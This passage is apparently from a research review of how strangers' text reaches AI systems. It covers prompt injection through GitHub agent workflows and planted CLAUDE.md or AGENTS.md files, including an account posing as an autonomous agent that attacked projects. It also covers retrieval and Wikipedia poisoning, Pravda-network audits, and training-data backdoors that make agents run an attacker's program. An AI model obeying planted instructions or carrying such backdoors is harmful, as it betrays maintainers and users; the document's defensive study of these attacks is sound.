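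The action's own repository ran a similar workflow. RyotaK describes how an attacker could have used it to change the action itself and so reach every project that relied on it. Anthropic fixed the check on 16 January 2026, four days after the report. RyotaK also found that Anthropic's sample workflow for sorting issues, which many projects had copied, let any GitHub user start the agent. Cline had used the same setting.

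Even a correct check on the author can miss a change in the text. Someone who had obtained the right to edit issues could wait for a maintainer to post one, then rewrite it before Claude fetched it. The check would still pass because a trusted person had opened the issue, even though the attacker had written the current text. Anthropic's remedy was to ignore text edited after the event that started the agent. *Claude Code Action Bug*, by Sood, describes a later version that again checked the person's rights against one event but used a different event as the cutoff for new comments. Because a repository can change while the agent is working, permission has to apply to a particular text from a particular author.

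### Files that agents read as project rules

Coding agents also look in the repository for standing instructions. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, Google's Gemini CLI reads GEMINI.md, and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md. Maintainers use these files to explain how to build the project or which conventions to follow. The agent's software loads the file before the agent starts its task and presents it as guidance from the project, which works well as long as the maintainers wrote it.

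Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks in which the pull request under review contains the instruction file. The workflow fetches the proposed version of the project, and the agent's software finds the file there and gives the contributor's text to the reviewing agent as instructions. The team ran real workflows on temporary repositories, without a maintainer's approval before each run. Both attacks placed in the file succeeded against seven of the nine models tested. When the team put the same text in the pull request's description instead, it failed in ten of the fourteen comparisons where the file had succeeded.

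One of these attacks changed the agent's judgement without stealing anything or needing access to tools. The pull request added code that checked secret tokens in a way that can leak them through small timing differences, and a code comment beside it described the comparison as safe against such leaks. Claude flagged the flaw when it was given only the change to review. It let the flaw through when it was also given a CLAUDE.md file with a statement that a separate security team reviewed such code. A human reviewer who believed that statement might have done the same.

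The two file attacks worked in all five runs on GitHub. They also worked on the code host GitLab and the AI-model platform Hugging Face. Results varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisting both attacks and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisting neither. Five runs are too few to call a model safe, because the team calculated that zero successful attacks in five runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

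Isbarov and colleagues argue that once the software has loaded such a file, a model cannot distinguish it from one the owner wrote. An incident from February 2026 was an exception. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes an account that presented itself as an autonomous AI agent and attacked a series of public projects. Datadog, one of the targets, counted 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the account across nine repositories. In one pull request, the account replaced a project's CLAUDE.md with instructions to commit an unauthorised change and post a false approval. The workflow loaded the new file as the project's rules, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow it and warned the maintainers. A second, subtler version also failed.

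The list of proposed changes given to the model included CLAUDE.md, so the model could infer that its own instructions came from the contributor. The workflow also allowed it only a few commands, none of which could alter files, so it could not have made the requested change even if it had followed the instructions. Several of the account's other attacks succeeded through ordinary programming flaws, without involving a language model. The AI reviewer was not the weak point in this campaign. If the file had already been merged, however, later sessions would have loaded it without a list of changes showing where it came from, and the reviewer would have lost its best clue.

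### Accepted or endorsed

A maintainer who merges a contribution endorses it only for what the review checked, such as whether a bug is gone and the tests still pass. But the merge brings in every line of the change, including lines unrelated to those checks.

Suppose a useful fix also adds a comment saying that an input has already passed a safety check, and a maintainer tests the fix and merges it without verifying the comment. Months later, a coding agent may read the comment and leave out a check that the program needs. The comment is still the contributor's claim, and the merge shows only that nobody objected to it. The same is true of a new line in AGENTS.md, but the consequences are larger because every agent that later works on the project may treat the line as an order. A reviewer may mistake it for documentation. Endorsing the line means deciding that agents should follow it, with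 whatever permissions their users have given them.

The reviewer must also have seen the text. Isbarov and colleagues cite an earlier attack, the Rules File Backdoor, in which invisible characters hid instructions in a rules file so that they survived human review. A maintainer who merges such a file has approved at most the visible part. If an agent reviews a pull request and follows instructions contained in it, the contributor has helped approve their own work. Removing the agent's power to merge does not solve this problem, because the maintainer who makes the final decision may rely on the agent's misleading review.

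Checks on the author no longer help once a contribution has been merged. In the *GitInject* tests, a filter that admitted only trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks it faced, but it would not have blocked an instruction file already in the project. A repository records who wrote each line and who merged it, information that is often lost in a customer database. But the software that loads instruction files doesn't use that record to decide how much authority to give them.

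One way to make the decision explicit, suggested in Claude's review of the February attack, is to name owners for CLAUDE.md and require their approval for any change to it. An owner would then approve the text as instructions, separately from the code that came with it. The rule would have to cover more than that file, because the project's workflow also loaded five other guidance files, on subjects such as security and error handling, and an instruction file can direct an agent to read any page in the repository.

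## Wiki edits and web pages: outside text that becomes evidence

Software projects have maintainers who decide what to merge, but a search assistant picks pages in seconds from a web that anyone can write to, and usually nobody checks them before the model reads them. A stranger's text can still contain instructions to the model, but more often it affects the answer because the model treats its claims as true.

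### How a passage gets chosen

Retrieval starts long before anyone asks a question. A crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds, collects web pages. Other software cuts them into passages and computes an *embedding* for each one, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding too and compares it with the stored ones, typically by

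$$s(q,p)=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{q}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{p}$ are the embeddings of the question and the passage. A score near 1 means that the two are about the same thing. Many systems also match keywords, and web search engines take account of how many other sites link to a page. The few best passages go into the context, and the model writes its answer from them.

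The score measures how closely a passage's subject matches the question, not whether the passage is true. For a question about a kettle's guarantee, a page that says the kettle has a ten-year guarantee and a page that says it has none will score almost the same. But the model receives the higher-scoring page as a search result, and developers train search assistants to base their answers on search results. *Promotion by retrieval* occurs when software selects a stranger's passage because it matches a question, and the model then relies on it as though someone had selected it for being right.

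Links from other sites give some protection on a busy subject, where a new page has to compete with established ones, but very little on a subject that only one page covers. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The journalist took first place, and the ranking was based on a championship that did not exist. Within a day, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not. Despite the post's title, the speed suggests that the systems retrieved the page rather than trained on it, since companies do not retrain their models overnight.

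### What a citation shows

Assistants usually attach links to an answer so that readers can check it. A link is decent evidence that the software found the page, but readers tend to infer much more from it. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, argues that chatbots make state propaganda look authoritative by citing it.

A chatbot may cite a page that doesn't support its answer. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found 34 answers that linked to a network of pro-Kremlin sites. Only four of those answers used the links to back a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected the site with disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one voice among "conflicting reports". Counting links would therefore overstate how often deception succeeds.

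Counting links can also miss sources that influenced an answer. In the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one produced citations. The researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

### How Wikipedia reviews edits

It matters most who checks the pages that assistants read most. Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. According to Indicator, a publication on digital deception, the researchers found that these agents often rely on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, however the user phrases the question.

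Most edits to English Wikipedia appear immediately and are reviewed afterwards. Volunteers patrol a list of recent changes, and many editors keep a watchlist of articles they care about. A program called ClueBot NG scores new edits and undoes, or *reverts*, likely vandalism, often within seconds. Reverting an edit saves a new version of the article that matches an earlier one, while the bad version stays in the page history.

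A small share of English Wikipedia articles have *pending changes* protection, which hides edits by new and unregistered users from most readers until a reviewer accepts them. German Wikipedia applies a similar rule to nearly all its articles. Reviewers look for vandalism, copyright violations and other obvious problems, but under the English guidelines they are not responsible for the accuracy of the edits they accept. Acceptance therefore shows only that a reviewer found no obvious problems, and a well-written false sentence can still be accepted.

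Suppose an assistant fetches an article between a bad edit and its reversion. It gets the bad sentence in the article's ordinary text, under Wikipedia's name, next to sentences that have stood for ten years. The page history would show that the sentence is three minutes old, but an assistant that takes only the article's text leaves the history behind. Reverting the edit does nothing to the copy. A search index keeps the sentence until the crawler comes back, and a report that a user has saved keeps it for good. (The same gap lets an attacker time an edit to reach a copy made for training.)

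How long a bad edit lasts depends heavily on the kind of edit. In *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with History Flow Visualizations*, Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004) found that editors repaired half of all mass deletions within about three minutes, but that the average repair time was about a week because a few deletions went unnoticed for so long. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) estimated that 42% of damage was repaired before more than one person had seen it. Software accounts for much of this speed. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) reported in *When the Levee Breaks* that reversion took almost twice as long when the bot ClueBot NG stopped working for a time.

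These figures are old and mostly describe obvious damage. Hoax articles are a better guide to subtle falsehoods. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) found in *Disinformation on the Web* that Wikipedians caught most hoaxes quickly, but a small number survived for a long time and gained links from other websites. Even that understates the problem, because researchers can measure how long a falsehood lasted only if someone eventually removed it.

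### How common hidden instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest published count of instructions planted in web pages. They searched 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

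| Who placed the text | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| Someone supplying content, such as a job posting | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

User comments make up only 1.8% of the injections but account for 81 of the 285 hosts. One operator can put the same line on thousands of pages with a single setting, while a comment usually affects one page, so commenting looks rarer when one counts injections than when one counts websites. Whether an operator or a commenter added the text matters less for an assistant than for a site's owner, because the operator of an unknown website is also a stranger to the user.

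The purposes are more varied than the word "attack" suggests. The team added injections found through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt whatever program read them, mostly by making it produce rubbish. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose automated visitors, for instance on sign-up forms. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. The 1,521 meant to improve a reputation come closest to the problem of false evidence. One site had text on 540 of its pages telling AI systems that the site was the authoritative source on its subject and that they should trust no other.

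About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. More than half of those that operators placed were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers do not display.

#### Why the count is a lower bound

Reading 1.2 billion pages with a language model would have cost too much, so the team searched for known phrases. They collected wordings from earlier research and incident reports and swapped in synonyms, which gave them 3,963 phrases. A search algorithm checked every page for all of them in a single pass and found 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Many were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers removed these by examining the surrounding text, largely in groups of near-identical cases, and kept fewer than half of the matches.

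Reviewing the matches removes false ones but cannot recover injections that contain none of the search phrases. The method also misses most instructions in other languages, text inside images, disguised wording, pages behind a login, and anything a site shows only to AI visitors, so the true number in those 1.2 billion pages is probably higher, and nobody knows by how much. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's current task outright, but many of their search phrases were commands to ignore previous instructions, so subtler injections had little chance of being counted.

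Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) used a similar approach, starting with pattern matching, then using Gemini to judge the intent of each match, then human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts at search promotion, requests to keep AI agents away, and a small number of mostly crude attempts at theft or destruction. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

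The two studies define their categories differently, so their results can't be combined to measure growth over time. In the first study, Khodayari and colleagues looked up their pages in the Internet Archive and found that 65.8% of those archived a year earlier already had an injection. This is good evidence that injections persist, but it doesn't establish a trend, because the sample excludes pages whose owners had removed the injections before October 2025.

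#### How often models obeyed

The team then gave 13 models the pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats, and asked for summaries. Plain text was the riskiest format. Models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and small models in 8%. The rate was 1.1% with the page's HTML code and 0.2% with the full server response. Plain text is probably riskier because it removes the clues that an instruction was hidden, so a line in invisible type looks the same as any other line.

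Failed runs lower the compliance rates for the longer formats, because a model that produces no summary can't be misled. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs failed because the page did not fit into the model's context. But leaving out the failed runs only raises the HTML rate to about 1.4%. A fourth format, a structured outline of the page as the browser displays it, failed in only 3.5% of runs and also had a compliance rate of 1.1%, which is better evidence that structure helps. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

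These rates are low, but the text was mostly crude and nobody had tuned it against the models tested. The test also looked only at summaries, so it did not measure what an agent with tools would have done next.

### False facts in poisoned collections

None of these scans would find the hot-dog ranking, because they search for commands and a false statement contains none. The evidence on false facts comes from experiments in which researchers add their own passages to a collection and observe the AI system's answers.

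Two things have to happen for such a passage to work:

$$P(\text{false answer}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{believed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built their attack around these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG* ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved text). One part of each passage resembled the question so that the search would select it, and another part led the model to the false answer. With five such passages per question in a collection of millions, models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The collection's size didn't protect it, because the search passes only a few passages to the model. But the system retrieved five passages by default, so the attacker's five could fill every place and leave the model with no other passages to compare them with.

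Later work removed that advantage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, needed only one planted passage per question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) showed in *Machine against the RAG* that a single document can also make a system decline to answer, apparently because it lacks the information. A user would have trouble recognising this as an attack, because systems sometimes do lack the information they need.

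The Cornell Tech team moved from research collections to the kind of pages that agents use in practice. Indicator reports that after the team appended as few as 13 words to a frequently used page, agents recommended products that did not exist, including a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. According to the blogger McKaye, who appears to describe the same experiment, the planted name reached the final report in 38% to 51% of the sessions that retrieved the page, and in 42% to 62% when the text was spread over several pages. These figures cover only the second factor in the equation, the chance that the text affects the report once a page is retrieved, so they don't by themselves support McKaye's conclusion that 13 words can alter roughly half of all sessions. The first factor, the chance of retrieval, should still be high for this attack, since the team chose pages that agents fetch often.

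An invented product is also an easy case, because no other page contradicts the claim that it exists. A false claim about a well-known bank would have to compete with the bank's own site and years of press coverage.

### The Pravda network: two audits, two answers

The best-known attempt to feed falsehoods to chatbots is the Pravda network. In *The Pravda Network and its Impacts on Large Language Models*, Kurek, Bonilla and colleagues describe it as more than 100 near-identical websites that redistribute news aligned with the Russian state. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, though The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a day. Many analysts infer that the articles are intended for machines rather than people.

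*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) is an audit of ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. It tested them on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. Ridl adds that the chatbots debunked the story in 48% of answers, declined to answer in 18%, and linked directly to Pravda sites in 56 of 450 answers.

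Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. They attributed these answers to *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones.

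#### Why the results differ

The choice of obscure or famous stories explains little of the difference between NewsGuard's results and the second study's. Ten of the second study's 13 questions were also on narrow claims, and five of those came from NewsGuard's report.

Wording probably matters more. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), one of NewsGuard's questions was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned the social network Truth Social, which he had not done. In *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix to the later study, the question is whether he had banned it. The first version presupposes the ban and prompts the chatbot for a motive, while the second lets it answer no. People ask both kinds of question, so neither wording is wrong, but they measure different things. Kurek and colleagues designed an audit that deliberately varies sceptical and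 unsceptical phrasing, and such a comparison could settle how much wording matters.

The later study also did not include six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots, and those six may have done worse. Its test took place nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report. By then, a search for the false stories could find NewsGuard's debunking and the press coverage of it, and the companies had had time to react. Nobody has shown that the delay lowered the figures, but it probably had some effect.

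Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of asking obscure questions, publishing too little of its method, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. The last charge is hard to assess without seeing the answers, because NewsGuard reported debunkings as a separate category. Alyukov and colleagues' own results are also limited, because their 416 answers came from 13 questions and so provide evidence about only 13 claims.

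#### Seeding and data voids can be the same thing

Alyukov and colleagues reason that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda links would turn up across all kinds of questions, whereas all 34 answers with such links came from narrow ones. But this pattern fits a deliberate campaign about as well as it fits accidental gaps in press coverage, because a propagandist who understands retrieval would target narrow questions, where a new page can outrank others. The pattern does count against the stronger claim that the network has changed what models say about Ukraine in general.

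Inventing an event creates a data void, because reliable outlets seldom publish articles about things that did not happen. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian town that Russian state media reported as captured. The group found no mainstream coverage of the capture and says this is because the capture had not happened.

Evidence of intent has to come from other sources. The newsletter International Intrigue cites leaked documents obtained by Bloomberg in which a Kremlin-linked unit describes creating 200,000 German web pages to influence AI sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network among Wikipedia's sources, so a false story can also reach an AI answer through Wikipedia, which has a better reputation than the network's own sites.

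### What the 2026 tests add

Later tests have found different rates, and much of the difference comes from the choice of questions. The think tank Demos examined how five models handled stories from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under sanctions. Miller, who co-wrote the study, describes it in *AI Manipulation*. The Global Disinformation Index questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects it chose because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream outlets ignore them.

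| Test | Subjects | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 stories spread by the Pravda network | 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 questions, ten on narrow claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos study described by Miller, 2026 | Stories from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | Subjects chosen as data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

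The last figure looks alarming mainly because it includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude stated the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. Mistral's share is close to the 33% that NewsGuard reported in 2025. Claude's is lower, but still well above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, even though the question about Volnoye only asked whether Russia had taken the town. Neutral wording therefore does not protect the user when the void is deep enough. The answer a user gets also depends partly on chance. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its replies ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to reporting it as fact.

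Demos also found answers that neither supported nor rejected the claims. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that 31% of answers used the group's stories without naming the source, and 52% rebutted them. The blog flyingpenguin accepts that leading questions draw out falsehoods about one time in six, but objects that the study does not show Russia rigged websites specifically for AI models.

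Chatbots do better on newer and more prominent stories. NewsGuard researchers and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) says the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Breaking news can still open a void for a few days. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video.

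One remedy is to stop the search from returning known propaganda sites. The Global Disinformation Index tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show whether the list made a difference. A list blocks only the sites on it, so a false claim can still reach the model from other pages that have copied it.

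## Scraped training data: outside text that becomes part of the model

Blocking a site in search results does not change what a model has already learned from it. Developers train models on huge collections of public text, much of it scraped from the same web that search assistants read. *Promotion by training* occurs when a stranger's text gets into such a collection and training adjusts the model to fit it, as it would for a page from a textbook.

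### From a web page to the model's parameters

Training data starts with a crawl, as retrieval does, and extraction software reduces each saved page to plain text. Filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or poorly written, and another program removes duplicates. The remaining text goes into *pretraining*, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token. In *post-training*, a series of shorter stages, the developer then uses selected examples and feedback to turn the model into an assistant.

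At each step of pretraining, the software takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t;B_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the model's parameters at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $L$ for the prediction error and $\eta$ for the size of the change. A batch mixes many documents, and the update adds their effects together. The next batch then changes the same parameters again. By the end, no parameter belongs to any one document, and nothing in the model records where it learned a claim.

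With retrieval, the software can log which passages it gave the model, and an investigator can remove one and ask the question again. To test a training document the same way, a developer would have to retrain the model without it. A developer who kept the dataset can search it for a false claim, but a match does not prove that the model learned the claim from the matching page.

A planted document may also get into the dataset and have no noticeable effect. An effective one either shifts what the model generally says about a subject or creates a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the context contains a particular trigger.

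### How often a stranger's comment gets in

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on someone else's website ends up in a training dataset. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections and replaced real comments with planted ones in their own saved copies, so that nothing appeared on a live site. They then ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models:

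$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, about twice the share of Dolma 3's documents that comes from Wikipedia (0.067%).

The filters removed most of these pages, but pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the filters were not recognising the planted text. They score each page as a whole, and therefore accept or reject a planted comment along with the article above it. Common Crawl captured no advertisements, which are another way to put text on other people's pages, because it saves a page before the browser has loaded them.

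Some developers also have a model rewrite scraped text before training. A faithful rewrite keeps a page's claims, including any false ones. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

These figures come from one open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. The simulation also could not account for spam protection that would have stopped some comments from appearing.

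### Expired domains and timed edits

Someone who posts comments across the web can't know which pages a dataset will include. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated two ways around that uncertainty.

The first exploits datasets made of links. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains expire after the maintainers compile the list. Anyone can then buy one and serve a different image under the old caption, much as Noma bought the lapsed domain that Salesforce still trusted. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets they studied. They bought several domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads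 in six months that they could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, in their own copy, and the model trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The second method exploits the fixed schedule on which Wikipedia publishes complete copies of the site. People building training datasets use these copies because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. At the time of the study, the copying software went through the articles in order at a steady pace, so the researchers could use the previous copy to predict when the software would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the copy would keep the edit even if someone later reverted it on the live site.

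Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The median across the Wikipedias they analysed was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits, and acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block anyone editing on that scale. The predictable timing matters more than the total number of articles to an attacker interested in only a few.

Since then, six of the ten image datasets have published hashes, short fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed. Three newer datasets the team checked had none. Hashes do little to protect a fresh crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare with. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. The team estimated that allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes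 would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers had acknowledged the weakness before the paper appeared.

The team also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain method against two of the datasets, and found none.

### A trigger planted with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch and planted documents that began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The poisoned models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.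 The attack failed with 100 documents. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The team followed a common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives the following shares:

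| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

If success had depended on the percentage of planted documents, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 of them, but 250 were enough. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. Another likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counter what the model learns from the planted documents. It may still have some effect, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in a separate experiment where the trigger made a model switch from English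 to German.

The study has clear limits. Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the leading commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. The team also did not test whether the backdoor survived post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex method of stealing data.

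According to Anthropic's summary of the study, an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the dataset, not the number needed, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. At Graf and colleagues' estimate of 0.13%, getting 250 pages included would take attempts on about 190,000 random pages, of which about 6,300 would have comment sections. Automated posting could manage that. But their planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, against 1,680 tokens for each of the documents that worked, so 250 comments would not necessarily plant a trigger.

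### Whether a trigger survives later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which came from planted documents. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

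The most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name. The user's own request can contain such a path, so the attacker does not have to insert anything later. After all the post-training, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. The rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, so the later stages did not remove the backdoor. When the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in the agent's context, the final rate was 10.5%.

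Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any one occasion. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per try would be enough:

$$1-(1-0.08)^{32}\approx 0.93$$

The measure is still a reasonable one for a path that an agent meets every day.

Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a manual might, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant carried it out. With the file-path trigger, the sample conversations reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model a false fact and that nothing in post-training corrected it. The agent could then act on the planted documents without any instruction in its context. Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

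This attack used far more text than the 250-document study, as a 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. They did not test the file-path trigger with fewer documents. A few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish, but there is no comparable evidence that so few can make an agent reliably run a harmful command.

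The success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% for the two larger ones. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any. Developers increasingly add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

Filtering is difficult because a filter would have to catch nearly all the planted documents, and plain prose has no unusual format to search for. Careful selection of the later training data has a similar weakness. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) warns that harmless-looking examples can pass content checks and still weaken a model's safety training. It adds that earlier studies mostly assumed the planted examples would survive selection, without testing this.

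### Shifting what a model says about a subject

A false claim can also affect a model's answers without any trigger. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and colleagues studied this risk for medicine in a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours for use in The Pile, a widely used training dataset. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, spread over 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

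The rise is modest, but ordinary testing would have missed it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the same experiment, reports that the poisoned model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The researchers also built a screen that checks a model's answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its warnings were correct. Because the screen checks answers, it can work even if nobody finds the article that caused the error, but only for subjects that have a reliable database.

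Graf and colleagues found that a shift in belief can fade. They planted short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and measured how often the model preferred the favoured company. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, planted text making up 0.1% of the training tokens raised that figure by 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean post-training, it was less than three points higher than in a model without planted text (54.0% against 51.3%). The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect.

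The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted were stronger in larger models, while the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more. Part of the reason may be that Hu and colleagues used more varied text. They generated documents across thousands of technical topics and dozens of styles, whereas Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts for each pair of companies. Training data also contains many other texts about well-known companies, which can weaken a planted preference, but almost nothing that would weaken a rule about an unusual trigger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish why model size had opposite effects.

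### Evidence from models in use

All these experiments used models that the researchers had trained or adapted themselves. It is harder to find out whether a stranger's text has poisoned a commercial model, because companies rarely publish their training data and many chatbots also search the web.

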